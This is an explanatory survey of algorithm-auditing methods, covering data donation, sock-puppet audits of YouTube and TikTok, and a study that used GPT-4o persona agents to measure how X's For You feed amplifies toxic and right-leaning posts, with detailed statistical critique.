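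The federal government has concentrated on requiring disclosure and collecting information. In August 2026 the FTC proposed a policy that would have companies disclose personalized pricing where customers would not expect it. The policy does not treat the practice as unlawful in itself, according to Baker McKenzie's *FTC proposes enforcement framework for personalized pricing* (2026). In October the agency ordered nine companies, including Instacart, Target and Walmart, to explain how they set prices. The orders are part of a market study and do not accuse anyone of breaking the law, as Faye James (2026) notes in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*. Each company has 45 days to document the inputs and tools it uses, information that the volunteers' screenshots could not provide.

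### Data donation

The Instacart volunteers all did the same task, whereas in a data donation, volunteers use a platform as they normally would and share a record of what it showed them. Data donation suits recommendation feeds because their content depends on years of a person's activity, which no common task could reproduce.

In 2020 Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, released RegretsReporter, an extension that let people report YouTube videos they regretted watching. In 2021 it published an analysis of 3,362 reports from a pool of 37,380 volunteers. YouTube had recommended 71 percent of the reported videos. Recommendations account for a large share of everything people watch on YouTube, so that figure alone doesn't show much, and Mozilla also compared rates. Volunteers were 40 percent more likely to regret a recommended video than one they had searched for.

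A second Mozilla study, in 2022, combined data donation with an experiment involving 22,722 volunteers. The extension added a button for rejecting a recommendation. Mozilla randomly assigned each volunteer to a group, which determined whether pressing the button sent YouTube a particular kind of feedback, such as a dislike, or nothing at all. Mozilla then compared the groups' later recommendations. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43 percent of unwanted recommendations, and "Not interested" prevented 11 percent. Random assignment let Mozilla attribute these differences to the feedback, which it could not have done from the earlier reports of regretted videos.

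Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi audited Twitter in 2023 with a similar extension. It recorded the posts that appeared in volunteers' timelines, while the researchers used Twitter's data service to collect posts from the accounts the volunteers followed. Comparing the two showed which posts the algorithm had favored. The researchers found that it amplified emotionally charged and toxic posts and treated accounts differently depending on their political leaning.

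Workers can donate data too. In 2025 researchers at the University of Oxford worked with Worker Info Exchange, a group that helps drivers obtain their data, to publish a study of Uber drivers' pay. British data protection law entitles people to a copy of the information a company holds about them, and 258 drivers shared records covering about 1.5 million trips. The researchers compared trips before and after Uber introduced a new pricing algorithm and found that drivers' hourly pay had fallen and Uber's share of fares had grown.

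Hacohen (2023) argues in *User-Based Algorithmic Auditing* that audits by users are more impartial than those that rely on a company's own disclosures, because the company does not control the evidence. This is only partly true of the Uber study, because Uber supplied the records, though it had kept them for its own purposes.

### Who volunteers

People who join an audit differ from people who don't, a problem known as self-selection. Many of the Instacart volunteers were Consumer Reports members who had helped with earlier projects, and all of them could use a shopping app and take screenshots while on a video call. Groundwork Collaborative acknowledges that the volunteers did not represent the US population.

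The volunteers' self-selection doesn't affect the main finding. If two people see different prices at the same moment, the difference exists however those people joined the study. If the software assigns prices at random, the share of volunteers who saw each price is also a fair estimate for that store and time, because a Consumer Reports member is as likely as anyone else to get the high price. Self-selection matters most if prices depend on personal data, a question the study left open. In that case, a group of keen, careful shoppers could see lower or higher prices than most people.

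Self-selection can ruin an estimate of how common an experience is. People who install the RegretsReporter extension probably have more regrets about YouTube than the average viewer, so their reports can't show how often viewers in general regret a video. Comparisons within the group are more reliable. A volunteer who is quick to complain can complain about both recommended videos and videos they searched for. Similarly, the Oxford researchers could compare the same drivers' pay before and after the change. Even so, the results may not apply to people who would never have joined.

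### Privacy

A screenshot of a shopping cart reveals little about anyone except the shopper, while a social media feed contains posts by other people who never agreed to take part. Some of these posts may be visible only to the author's followers. Facebook cited privacy in 2021 when it shut down the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political advertisements through volunteers' browsers.

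Donors need to know what an extension records, who will see it and how to withdraw. Their consent doesn't cover the other people in their feeds, so researchers have to protect those people by collecting less. An audit of advertisements can leave out friends' posts, and an audit of toxic language can score each post on the volunteer's computer and upload only the score. Without the posts, though, nobody can check later whether the scores were right.

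## How scripted accounts record what YouTube recommends

Collecting records of real people's feeds through data donation is hard to justify when those people are small children. In *Empire Amplifier*, Escher, Yrysov and colleagues (2026) used scripted accounts, known as sock puppets, to study what YouTube recommends to children in Kyrgyzstan without monitoring large numbers of them. The accounts watched videos as a child or parent might and recorded what YouTube recommended next.

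### A question from families in Bishkek

The question came from an earlier study in Bishkek, the capital, in which researchers spent about eight months with 15 Kyrgyz families. Many of the children spoke only Russian, even when adults addressed them in Kyrgyz. Parents and teachers often blamed YouTube, and they had some reason to, since 70 of the 74 videos the researchers saw children watching were in Russian. But the researchers could not tell from watching the children whether YouTube steered them toward Russian or the children chose it themselves. One family blocked popular Russian bloggers, hoping for more Kyrgyz videos, and reported that the children then watched almost everything in English.

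The families also shaped the audit's design. Children found videos through the homepage, searches and suggested videos, so the researchers tested all three routes. Relatives often shared phones and televisions, which gave the researchers an idea for a remedy to test. When the team repeated the audit in Algeria, they expected YouTube to favor French, but it mostly recommended recitations of the Quran. They needed local knowledge of what worried people there to interpret the result.

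### Six steps and the choices they involve

A sock puppet audit has six steps, and each involves a choice that can change the result.

1. Define the types of user. Escher and colleagues created four: a child or an adult, watching in Kyrgyz or in Russian. The most important choice is which videos represent each type. The team used the top ten results in each language for searches that Google Trends listed as popular in Kyrgyzstan in May 2023. Google does not explain how it decides which searches reflect children's interests, so the researchers compared its 59 children's terms with what they had seen in families, and could confirm 35.
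2. Give each puppet a history. These puppets watched their ten videos for about five minutes each. They did not sign in, because YouTube also tracks signed-out visitors through cookies. The length and uniformity of the history matter most. A very short history may have no effect, while a long run of similar videos may resemble nobody's viewing. Escher and colleagues acknowledge that ten in a row signaled an unusually strong preference.
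3. Hold everything else constant. Each puppet ran in its own copy of the Firefox browser, set to Kyrgyz, on a computer in Kyrgyzstan. The main decision is whether to use a puppet again. One that had already watched Russian cartoons would carry that history into its next test, so the team used each puppet only once.
4. Record the recommendations. YouTube makes them in four places: the homepage, the search results, the video that plays automatically when one ends, and the sidebar next to the current video. Where researchers look matters most, because these places can favor different videos.
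5. Classify what the platform showed. Students in Bishkek labeled the languages in 10,741 videos by hand, because no public software could transcribe spoken Kyrgyz. Two students checked each video and a third settled disagreements. The results depend heavily on how researchers define the categories. For example, the students disagreed about whether a *Tom and Jerry* cartoon counted as English when the only English was on its title card.
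6. Compare the groups. The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. A child's recommendations might contain more Russian than an adult's but less than the child would have chosen alone.

### What YouTube recommended in Kyrgyzstan

The first experiment tested what new visitors see. The team opened YouTube's homepage 232 times in Bishkek and 232 times in Kochkor, a village about 200 kilometers away. In Bishkek, Kyrgyz and Russian videos appeared about equally often. In Kochkor, slightly more Russian than Kyrgyz videos appeared, but the gap narrowly missed statistical significance. The team detected no difference between the two places, even though 23 percent of Bishkek's residents are native Russian speakers and fewer than one in a thousand people in Kochkor's region are.

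In the second experiment, puppets ran 432 searches. Russian and Kyrgyz words mostly brought up videos in their own language, but many names that interest children, such as Minecraft and Harry Potter, look the same in both. For these shared terms, the odds of a Russian result were 4.8 times the odds of a Kyrgyz one. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if 15 percent of the results were in Kyrgyz, for instance, 46 percent would be in Russian.) Searches on children's subjects also returned more Russian and far fewer Kyrgyz videos than searches on adult subjects, even when the team used equal numbers of searches in each language.

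The third experiment followed puppets as they browsed. After watching its ten videos, each puppet took eight steps, either choosing a recommendation or returning to the homepage each time. Puppets that had watched Russian children's videos kept getting mostly Russian videos, and those that had watched Kyrgyz adult videos kept getting mostly Kyrgyz ones. Puppets that had watched Kyrgyz children's videos got mostly Kyrgyz videos at first, but by the eighth step YouTube was recommending more English videos, and more wordless videos, than Kyrgyz ones. This supports the parents' complaint that YouTube does not keep offering Kyrgyz videos to children who want them. It is weaker evidence that YouTube pushes those children toward Russian, because the recommendations shifted toward English and wordless videos.

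YouTube had plenty of Kyrgyz videos for children, with more than 1,300 hours on two channels alone. Escher and colleagues add that if supply determined the recommendations, English would dominate, since it is the most common language of uploads. They list local popularity as a possible cause, and this evidence does not rule it out. Their audit measured the imbalance but did not identify the rule that produced it.

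The remedy worked in simulation. Some puppets watched ten Kyrgyz videos aimed at adults, paused for five minutes and then watched ten children's videos, to simulate a parent handing over a phone. When the children's videos were also in Kyrgyz, Kyrgyz recommendations outnumbered both Russian and English ones at all eight steps, and many of the most frequent recommendations were Kyrgyz films. Sharing increased the number of Kyrgyz recommendations even when the children's videos were in Russian. However, the puppets on shared devices had watched twice as many videos as the others, so more Kyrgyz viewing of any kind might have had a similar effect. The simulated families also had less than two hours of viewing history, while a real phone has months or years.

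### Does YouTube lead viewers or follow them?

The choice of baseline also helps explain a dispute over whether YouTube draws Americans toward political extremes. In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) trained 100,000 sock puppets. Each watched 100 videos, for 30 seconds apiece, from one of five political categories, from very left to very right. The researchers recorded each puppet's homepage, then had it follow YouTube's "up next" recommendations from a randomly chosen video up to 20 times.

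They estimated each video's politics from its audience on Twitter. They found people who had tweeted the video and counted how many well-known left-wing accounts ($L$) and right-wing accounts ($R$) those people followed. The video's slant was

$$\frac{R-L}{R+L},$$

which runs from −1 for an entirely left-wing audience to +1 for an entirely right-wing one.

YouTube mostly showed partisan puppets more of what they had watched. The first video on the homepage was very right for 65.5 percent of the very-right puppets and very left for 58 percent of the very-left ones. As the puppets followed recommendations, the videos they were shown became only slightly more extreme. Among videos that matched the puppet's politics, the average slant moved from 0.77 to 0.79 for very-right puppets and from −0.75 to −0.79 for very-left ones.

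Haroon and colleagues also looked for channels that earlier researchers had classed as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic. These channels supplied 1.2 percent of recommendations at the first step and 2.5 percent at the tenth, the highest share, but 36 percent of the puppets received at least one such recommendation. Even a small share can reach many viewers over a long session. If each of 20 recommendations had an independent 2 percent chance of coming from one of these channels, about a third of viewers would see at least one.

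Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, objected that audits of this kind lack the comparison needed to blame the algorithm. An audit may find that a scripted account gets partisan recommendations, but it does not show what a similar person would have watched without following them. Their study, published in a journal in 2024, took viewing histories from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing was recorded by the market research company Nielsen between October 2021 and December 2022.

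For each of 125 selected histories, four signed-in bots watched the same 60 videos that the real person had watched. One bot then continued with the next 60 videos in that person's history. The others stopped imitating the person and followed a rule: always take the top sidebar recommendation, pick a sidebar video at random, or pick a homepage video at random. The researchers calculated

$$\text{preference}=y_{\text{person}}-y_{\text{rule}},$$

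where each $y$ is the partisanship of the videos watched. A positive result means that the person's own viewing was more partisan than what the recommendations alone would have supplied.

The gap was positive for all three rules. It was small for people who watched centrist news and widest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos, a rare group that the researchers oversampled. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to watching what a moderate person had watched. After about 30 of these videos, far-right videos had almost disappeared from the sidebar, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90. Hosseinmardi and colleagues concluded that YouTube's recommendations had, if anything, a moderating influence, at least since the company changed its algorithm in 2019.

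The two sets of results are more compatible than the conclusions suggest. In the audit by Haroon and colleagues, the top homepage video was very right for 65.5 percent of the very-right puppets and 24.1 percent of the centrist ones, so YouTube was clearly responding to political history. But the very-right puppets had watched only very-right videos, so their homepages were more mixed than their past viewing, even though they leaned far to the right compared with the centrists' homepages.

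The same audit can show a rise or a fall depending on the baseline. Haroon and colleagues report that the share of very-right videos was 37 percent higher at the end of the very-right puppets' trails than at the start. But the researchers chose the starting videos at random, and at the first recommendation the share was already about 70 percent higher than at the start, so it fell between the first recommendation and the end of the trail.

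The counterfactual bots replayed the histories of people who had used YouTube with its recommendations on, so some of what the researchers call preference may reflect earlier recommendations. The experiment is a good test of what happens when someone stops choosing videos and starts following the algorithm, but it cannot show what that person would have watched if YouTube had never recommended anything.

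Audit results also depend on interpretation and measurement. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?*, an earlier version of the study by Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues (2022), reported that recommendations led to "increasingly radical" videos. In that analysis, the slant on the far right rose from 0.78 to 0.83. The published version reports a smaller increase and says that it was not meaningful. Haroon and colleagues also found that YouTube favored the right, whereas *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, a 2023 audit with 360 bots, found that it favored the left. The 2023 team gave every bot a new account, while Haroon's puppets were not signed in. Hosseinmardi's tests showed that signing in changes how closely recommendations match a viewing history.

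### TikTok during the 2024 election

TikTok's "For You" feed plays one recommended video after another, so users have less to choose from than on YouTube, and a script that watches whatever comes next is closer to normal use than it is on YouTube. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) is by the same team as the 2023 audit of YouTube. Each week from April 30, 2024, the researchers opened 21 new accounts and set their locations to New York, Texas or Georgia. Most of the accounts spent a day watching up to 400 videos from either Democratic or Republican channels, then six days watching the feed. A neutral group in Georgia watched only the feed.

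Of 567 attempted experiments, 323 succeeded, producing 284,093 recommendations over 27 weeks. Republican accounts received about 11.5 percent more content that matched their politics than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts received about 7.5 percent more content from the opposing side. (*TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), the preprint, put the first gap at 11.8 percent.)

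These figures are probably percentage points, since the relative difference in opposing content was much larger. Attacks on Democrats made up 14.2 percent of the partisan videos that Democratic accounts received, while attacks on Republicans made up 5.8 percent of those that Republican accounts received. Both groups rarely received videos praising the other party, so attacks on Democrats account for most of the imbalance.

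Popularity did not explain the skew in TikTok's recommendations. Ibrahim and colleagues built 48 models of what TikTok would recommend if it relied only on public measures such as likes, comments and follower counts, and the actual skew was substantially larger than these models predicted. The researchers could not determine whether the cause was TikTok's rules, the supply of videos or user signals that only the company can see.

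The choice of training videos leaves another explanation open. The researchers matched Democratic and Republican channels by followers and likes, but 8 of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to officeholders, while the Republican set leaned toward independent creators. TikTok may recommend different videos to people who watch senators than to people who watch commentators, whatever the party. The classification was also incomplete because three language models were used to classify videos' politics from English transcripts, which only about a quarter of the recommendations had.

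After November 11, TikTok stepped up its detection of automated accounts, which ended the data collection. The researchers could not find out whether the skew outlasted the election.

### Do scripted accounts behave like people?

Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on what real viewers click and that their scripted accounts always followed the recommendation. A viewer with a 90 percent chance of accepting each recommendation would accept 20 in a row only about 12 percent of the time. Someone who leaves autoplay running could still watch all 20 without choosing any of them, so a real person could watch the same sequence as the scripted accounts, though this is probably not typical.

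Each set of counterfactual bots started from one real person's history, so the bots can be compared directly with that person. The bots that then followed a rule watched different videos from the person, and the difference was greatest for people who already watched a lot of far-right content. Puppets that only follow recommendations are therefore likely to understate how much partisan content these viewers watch. Replaying real histories is more realistic, but Hosseinmardi and colleagues had to shorten the viewing times and compress months of activity into two or three days. Their data also left out viewing on phones.

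Ibrahim and colleagues looked for signs of the TikTok skew in a survey of 1,008 American users. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say their feeds had moved toward their own party. This loosely agrees with the audit, but the sample was not representative, people had to remember a year of videos, and Republicans and Democrats may judge the same feed differently. The bots' accounts were also a week old at most and claimed to belong to people aged 22 to 24, so the measured gap may not apply to older users or long-established accounts.

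These doubts matter more for some uses than for others. A paired test of two puppets with different histories can be sound even if neither behaves much like a person. An estimate of how many people see extremist videos needs realistic behavior, which some researchers try to produce with persona agents, as in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026). Other tests need little realism. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026), for example, checked whether the official research interfaces of TikTok and Instagram returned the posts that users saw.

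Scripted accounts are also good for testing a platform's controls, because a script can press a button exactly as a person would. Northeastern University (2026) reported in June on test accounts that used TikTok's "Not Interested" button. Pressing it generally removed more unwanted videos than swiping past them did, and for sports betting it did so in four out of five runs. After the accounts stopped pressing it, videos on some subjects came back, cooking especially quickly.

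Researchers need human participants, not sock puppets, to learn whether recommendations change people's minds. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, published in February 2025, reports experiments in which participants chose up to five political videos from either a balanced set of YouTube recommendations or a set that mostly matched the last video they had watched. The slanted recommendations had little effect on how polarized their views became, though each person took part in only one viewing session.

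## How 1,120 accounts run by a language model measured X's feed

The scripted accounts in the YouTube and TikTok audits followed rules that researchers wrote in advance, such as always watching the next video. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues instead gave each account on X an invented persona and had a language model decide how that person would react to every post. They planned 1,120 of these persona agents, but only 826 ran. The researchers used the agents to measure what X's algorithm adds to a feed, and to test whether X shows people different posts because of who they are or because of how they behave.

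### Separating the profile from the behavior

Suppose 60-year-olds on X see more toxic posts than 25-year-olds. X may be selecting posts based on their birth dates, or 60-year-olds may react to different posts. Data from real users can't separate these explanations, because researchers can't change a person's age while keeping their habits the same. Scripted accounts often have the same problem. In the Kyrgyz audit of YouTube, an account counted as a child's because it watched children's videos, so researchers couldn't change its identity without changing its behavior.

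Morosini and colleagues set out to measure

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid s_1,\pi]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid s_0,\pi].$$

Here $Y$ summarizes what an account saw, for example the share of its posts that were toxic. The values $s_0$ and $s_1$ are two settings of a signal that the platform can see or guess, such as ages of 25 and 60. The user's policy, $\pi$, is the complete rule for how the user reacts to posts. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all the feeds that could have resulted, and the vertical bar means "given". The expression is therefore the change in the average $Y$ when the signal changes while the policy stays the same.

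An ordinary comparison between two kinds of user changes the policy too, from $\pi_0$ to $\pi_1$, and so adds two effects together:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y\mid s_1,\pi_1]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid s_0,\pi_1]}_{\text{profile}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y\mid s_0,\pi_1]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid s_0,\pi_0]}_{\text{behavior}}.$$

Suppose 8 percent of the posts shown to older users are toxic, compared with 5 percent for younger users. If someone with a young profile who behaved like the older users would see 7 percent, then the profile accounts for 1 point of the 3-point gap and behavior accounts for the other 2.

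Accounts with the same policy can still act differently if X shows them different posts. If X shows the "older" account angrier posts, the account will react to them, and X will respond to those reactions. The quantity includes this whole loop, which is sensible because real users go through it too.

A script could also keep the same rule while the account's birth date changes, so the comparison does not strictly need a language model. But unlike a script, a model can react to posts nobody anticipated in a way that roughly fits the person it is imitating.

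### The personas and their accounts

The researchers drew each persona's age, gender, race, education and city from US census figures, and adjusted the ages to match those of Twitter's users. They then assigned each persona one of nine political types that the Pew Research Center uses to sort Americans, ranging from "Faith and Flag Conservatives" to the "Progressive Left". Eight of the 14 personas leaned left and six leaned right. One was a white Hispanic man from Nevada, aged 30 to 49, with a high school education and Faith and Flag politics.

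Each persona had 80 planned accounts, divided at random into four groups of 20. In the baseline group, the profile matched the persona. Each of the other groups changed only the age, the gender or the location. For the man from Nevada, one group had birth dates that made him 65 or older, one had women's names, and one connected from Texas. The model's instructions were the same in all four groups, so the accounts with women's names still reacted to posts as the man from Nevada.

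X asks for a birth date at registration, but it has to infer gender from a name and location from an internet connection. If changing the name makes no difference to the feed, X may ignore gender, or it may never have inferred it. A name can also suggest age or ethnicity. For one persona, the researchers changed the location from California to California. They set locations by state, so that group probably did not differ from its baseline.

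OpenAI's GPT-4o controlled the accounts. Each account first chose whom to follow from X's suggestions. From November 5, 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to November 28, the accounts were scheduled to open X eight times a day for about ten minutes each time. Half of these sessions used the algorithmic For You feed and half used the chronological Following feed.

For each post, the model received the persona's description, the text, the author's name, any image, and the numbers of likes, reposts and replies. It restated the post, explained its reaction and chose one of four actions: like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. Its instructions were to react, rather than ignore the post, at least once every five posts. The model had no memory of previous posts and so could not keep count, but it reacted far more often than that. Of 243,259 recorded decisions,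 57.1 percent were to read the replies, 37.1 percent to ignore the post and 5.8 percent to like it. The accounts followed only 13 new authors in total and wrote nothing. The team cites a ruling in *Sandvig v. Barr* as its legal ground for breaking X's terms of service.

### What the For You feed added

To compare the feeds, the researchers calculated an amplification ratio for each kind of post:

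$$A=\left(\frac{\bar r_{\text{For You}}}{\bar r_{\text{Following}}}-1\right)\times 100\%.$$

Each $\bar r$ is the average share of posts of that kind in one of the feeds. The researchers averaged over each account's days first and then over accounts, so an account that ran for 20 days counts the same as one that ran for 10. Twitter had used a similar ratio in an experiment on its own users, but each of them saw only one of the two feeds, while here every account saw both and served as its own comparison.

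A program called Detoxify identified toxic posts. A second language model, gpt-oss-20b, labeled each post as political or not, and each political post as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. It also labeled posts as polarizing if they set social groups against each other in moral terms. "Widely followed" below means the author had more followers than the median author in the sample.

| Kind of post | Share of Following feed | Amplification (95% interval) | Implied share of For You feed |
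|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% (+14.4 to +69.7) | 5.4% |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | +32.3% (+23.7 to +41.6) | 18.5% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% (+15.8 to +31.9) | 18.4% |
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% (+9.1 to +19.8) | 43.4% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% (−14.6 to +2.1) | 6.1% |
| By widely followed authors | 64.5% | +3.4% (−6.1 to +16.7) | 66.7% |

The last column multiplies the first by the amplification. For toxic posts, this gives $3.9\times1.392\approx5.4$ percent, so someone who reads a hundred posts in For You sees one or two more toxic ones than in Following. The ends of the interval give a range of 4.5 to 6.6 percent. Toxic posts have the largest percentage increase, but political posts have the largest increase in number, about five in every hundred.

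The averages conceal large differences between left-leaning and right-leaning personas.

| Kind of post | Amplification for left-leaning personas | Amplification for right-leaning personas |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | +80.3% (+50.4 to +109.7) | −4.0% (−16.7 to +12.0) |
| Polarizing | +36.9% (+26.6 to +46.6) | +25.8% (+14.7 to +43.1) |
| Right-leaning | +22.3% (+11.5 to +34.2) | +24.5% (+16.2 to +37.2) |
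| Left-leaning | −1.4% (−10.9 to +8.9) | −17.0% (−28.5 to −5.5) |

For both left- and right-leaning personas, the For You feed contained more right-leaning posts than the Following feed, but no more left-leaning ones. Morosini and colleagues conclude that X's algorithm favored the right in general rather than simply giving people more of what they agreed with. They do not explain why only left-leaning personas got more toxic posts. One possibility is that these agents opened the replies to posts they disliked, and X's algorithm counted this as interest.

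The intervals come from repeatedly drawing personas at random from the set and recalculating the result. This is reasonable because accounts with the same persona behave alike, but there are only eight personas on one side and six on the other, and intervals based on so few groups tend to be too narrow. The gap in toxic posts is so large that a wider interval would probably still exclude zero, but a wider interval for the drop in left-leaning posts shown to right-leaning personas might include it.

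### Changing an age, a name or a location

To test the profile signals, the researchers used the difference between the two feeds' shares. Many accounts saw no toxic posts in Following on a given day, so the ratio would have been undefined. The researchers first estimated the average effect of each signal across all personas. Of the 18 tests, one for each combination of three signals and six kinds of post, two passed the usual 5 percent threshold: an older age raised the extra share of toxic posts by 0.8 percentage points, and a more urban state lowered the extra share of polarizing posts by 1.6 points.

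Two such results in 18 tests are weak evidence. If no signal had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be $1-0.95^{18}$, or 60 percent. The researchers therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to the p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as large as the one observed if there is no real effect. The correction sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the first with $0.05/18\approx0.003$, the second with twice that, and so on. The two smallest were 0.024 and 0.031, and neither result was statistically significant after the correction.

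The researchers then estimated the effects separately for each persona. This gave 42 effects for each kind of post, one for every combination of persona and signal, and they tested jointly whether all 42 could be zero. They rejected this hypothesis for all six kinds of post, with p-values from below 0.001 to 0.022, and these results did survive correction. Morosini and colleagues conclude that X responds to profile signals differently for different users, and that the responses cancel out in the average.

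This conclusion goes a little further than the test, which rejected the idea that every effect is zero but did not show that the effects differ. Some accounts also became older while others became younger, and some changed from a man's name to a woman's while others did the reverse. Even if X treated age the same way for everyone, some of the 42 effects would therefore be positive and others negative. The averaged analysis took direction into account and found no consistent response, so these opposite changes can't be the whole explanation. But X could still apply one rule to everyone that the averaged analysis would miss, such as treating people aged 30 to 49 differently from both younger and older users.

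Across all six kinds of post, 26 of the 252 effects passed the 5 percent threshold. Chance alone would produce about $252\times0.05=12.6$. The tests are not independent; if they were, a count as high as 26 would be very unlikely. Some posts count in several tests, since a right-leaning post is also a political one. All three changed groups for a persona are also compared with the same baseline group of about 16 accounts, so if that group happened to see an unusual mix of posts, up to 18 effects would shift together.

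Each combination of persona and profile had only about 15 working accounts, and standard errors calculated from so few are often too small. If this raised the false alarm rate from 5 to 8 percent, chance would produce about 20 significant results. It could also affect the joint tests. Even at 5 percent, about half of the 26 significant results would be false alarms, with no way to tell which. Morosini and colleagues call this part of the work exploratory and suggest running hundreds of personas.

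### Do the model's biases cancel?

GPT-4o may misjudge how a Nevada conservative would react to a post. Morosini and colleagues argue that this does not matter for the profile comparisons, because the same model ran every account and its biases cancel when they subtract one group from another. Let $b(s)$ be the amount by which the model's unrealistic behavior changes the outcome when the profile shows signal $s$. The experiment then measures

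$$\text{difference for real users}+b(s_1)-b(s_0).$$

The bias cancels only if $b(s_1)=b(s_0)$, meaning that it has the same effect whatever the profile shows. The researchers accept this condition when they limit the claim to "additive" bias.

The condition could easily fail. X might use an account's birth date while it has little other data on the account, then stop once the account has reacted to enough posts. Agents that react to 63 percent of posts would get past that stage faster than most people, and the experiment would miss an effect of age on new human users. The experiment would still correctly measure how X treats these agents, but the result would not apply to people.

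Cancellation also doesn't help with the amplification results, because they compare two feeds instead of two profiles. The agents' reactions influence For You but barely affect Following, which is chronological. If GPT-4o opened the replies to hostile posts more often than people do, X may have recommended more hostile posts. The researchers acknowledge this, but their day-by-day figures suggest the effect was modest overall, since For You already amplified toxic posts by 37.9 percent on the accounts' first day, when the accounts had little history.

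The agents' behavior can be compared with that of more than a thousand real X users whom Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tracked in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. These users liked 4 to 5.5 percent of the posts they saw, close to the agents' 5.8 percent. But they viewed an average of 158 posts a day, while the agents made about 25 decisions a day.

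Another weakness is that the persona descriptions give age, gender, race, education, location and a full paragraph about politics, but no job, family or hobbies. A model given mostly political information about a person may portray them as a caricature. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) examines how the way researchers write personas drives polarization in simulated social networks. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025), models imitating real users wrote few toxic replies without examples of those users' posts. Given examples, Gemini models often wrote toxic replies, at a higher rate than humans did. These results don't apply directly to the agents on X, which wrote no replies, but they suggest that the size and even the direction of a model's bias depend on the prompt.

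### New accounts in an unusual month

Every account was new, and X may have a standard feed for people it has no data on. Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024), in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, ran 120 sock puppets on X from early October to mid-November 2024. Thirty of them followed nobody and only scrolled. Among the 20 authors X recommended most to these accounts, right-leaning ones received 30 percent of the exposure and left-leaning ones 13 percent. Morosini's first-day results are consistent with this. For You contained 21.7 percent fewer left-leaning posts than Following that day, and the gap shrank to about 6 percent over the first week as X collected more data on the accounts.

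Ye and colleagues also found that partisan accounts saw more of their own side, while Morosini and colleagues found that left-leaning personas got no extra left-leaning posts. These findings are compatible because the studies used different baselines. Ye and colleagues compared a left-leaning account with a politically balanced one, while Morosini and colleagues compared a left-leaning account's For You feed with its Following feed. An account can see more left-leaning posts than a balanced account does and still see no more of them in For You than in Following.

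The agents picked the accounts they followed from X's suggestions, so the Following feed was not a neutral baseline either. It contained more than twice as many right-leaning posts as left-leaning ones, although most personas leaned left. If X's suggestions already favored the right, the amplification ratio does not include that part of the tilt.

The 294 accounts that never ran failed verification during creation. Morosini and colleagues argue that this only reduced the sample, because accounts with the same persona and profile are interchangeable. Their argument is mostly convincing, but failure rates differed somewhat between conditions. In the baseline condition, 219 of the 280 planned accounts started, compared with 191 of 280 in the condition with changed locations. A spread this wide across the four conditions would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time. If X's checks were stricter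 on some kinds of profile, the accounts that passed may not be typical. Losses after the start are less of a concern because accounts stayed active for similar periods in all four conditions, with averages between 12.8 and 13.4 days and an overall median of 12.

Donald Trump won the election as the experiment began, and his supporters' posts may have been unusually numerous and popular that month. Results about feeds can depend on the month studied. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models how users would engage with posts in a chronological feed. Such a feed reduces engagement on average but increases it in about a third of the months studied.

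Labeling errors can also distort the ratios. If the software misses a fifth of toxic posts in both feeds, both shares fall by a fifth and the ratio stays the same. But false alarms make the difference between the feeds look smaller. If the software wrongly flagged 2 percent of harmless posts in both, a true increase of 39 percent would look like 26 percent. Errors that are more common in one feed could push the ratio either way. The researchers checked their political and polarization labels against 200 posts they had labeled by hand. If those posts were typical of the Following feed, only about 13 of them leaned left, too few to judge reliably how well the model recognizes left-leaning posts.

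Following shows only posts from accounts the user follows, while For You adds posts from strangers. The ratio therefore measures the effect of switching feeds, not how X ranks a given set of posts. In the audit by Ye and colleagues, strangers wrote 56 to 59 percent of the posts partisan accounts saw. If the share here was 57 percent, and posts from followed accounts were 3.9 percent toxic in both feeds, strangers' posts would need to be about 6.5 percent toxic to bring For You up to 5.4 percent. The whole increase could come from the strangers' posts X adds, with no change in how it ranks posts from followed accounts.

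### Experiments with real users of X

Studies of real people's feeds support the main amplification results. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) collected the first ten posts from the algorithmic and chronological feeds of 806 Twitter users in February 2023 and asked the users to judge them. The algorithm's posts expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 standard deviations more hostility toward the other political side. All the significant results remained significant after a strict correction for testing 26 outcomes. Users also had less desire to see the algorithm's political posts than those in the chronological feed, a judgment that persona agents cannot make for anyone.

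For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran a seven-week experiment with 4,965 users in the summer of 2023. Some of the users installed a browser extension that recorded the first hundred posts in both feeds. Conservative posts were 19.9 percent more common in the algorithmic feed, close to the agents' 23.3 percent. Liberal posts were 3.1 percent more common, and posts by news organizations were 58.1 percent less common.

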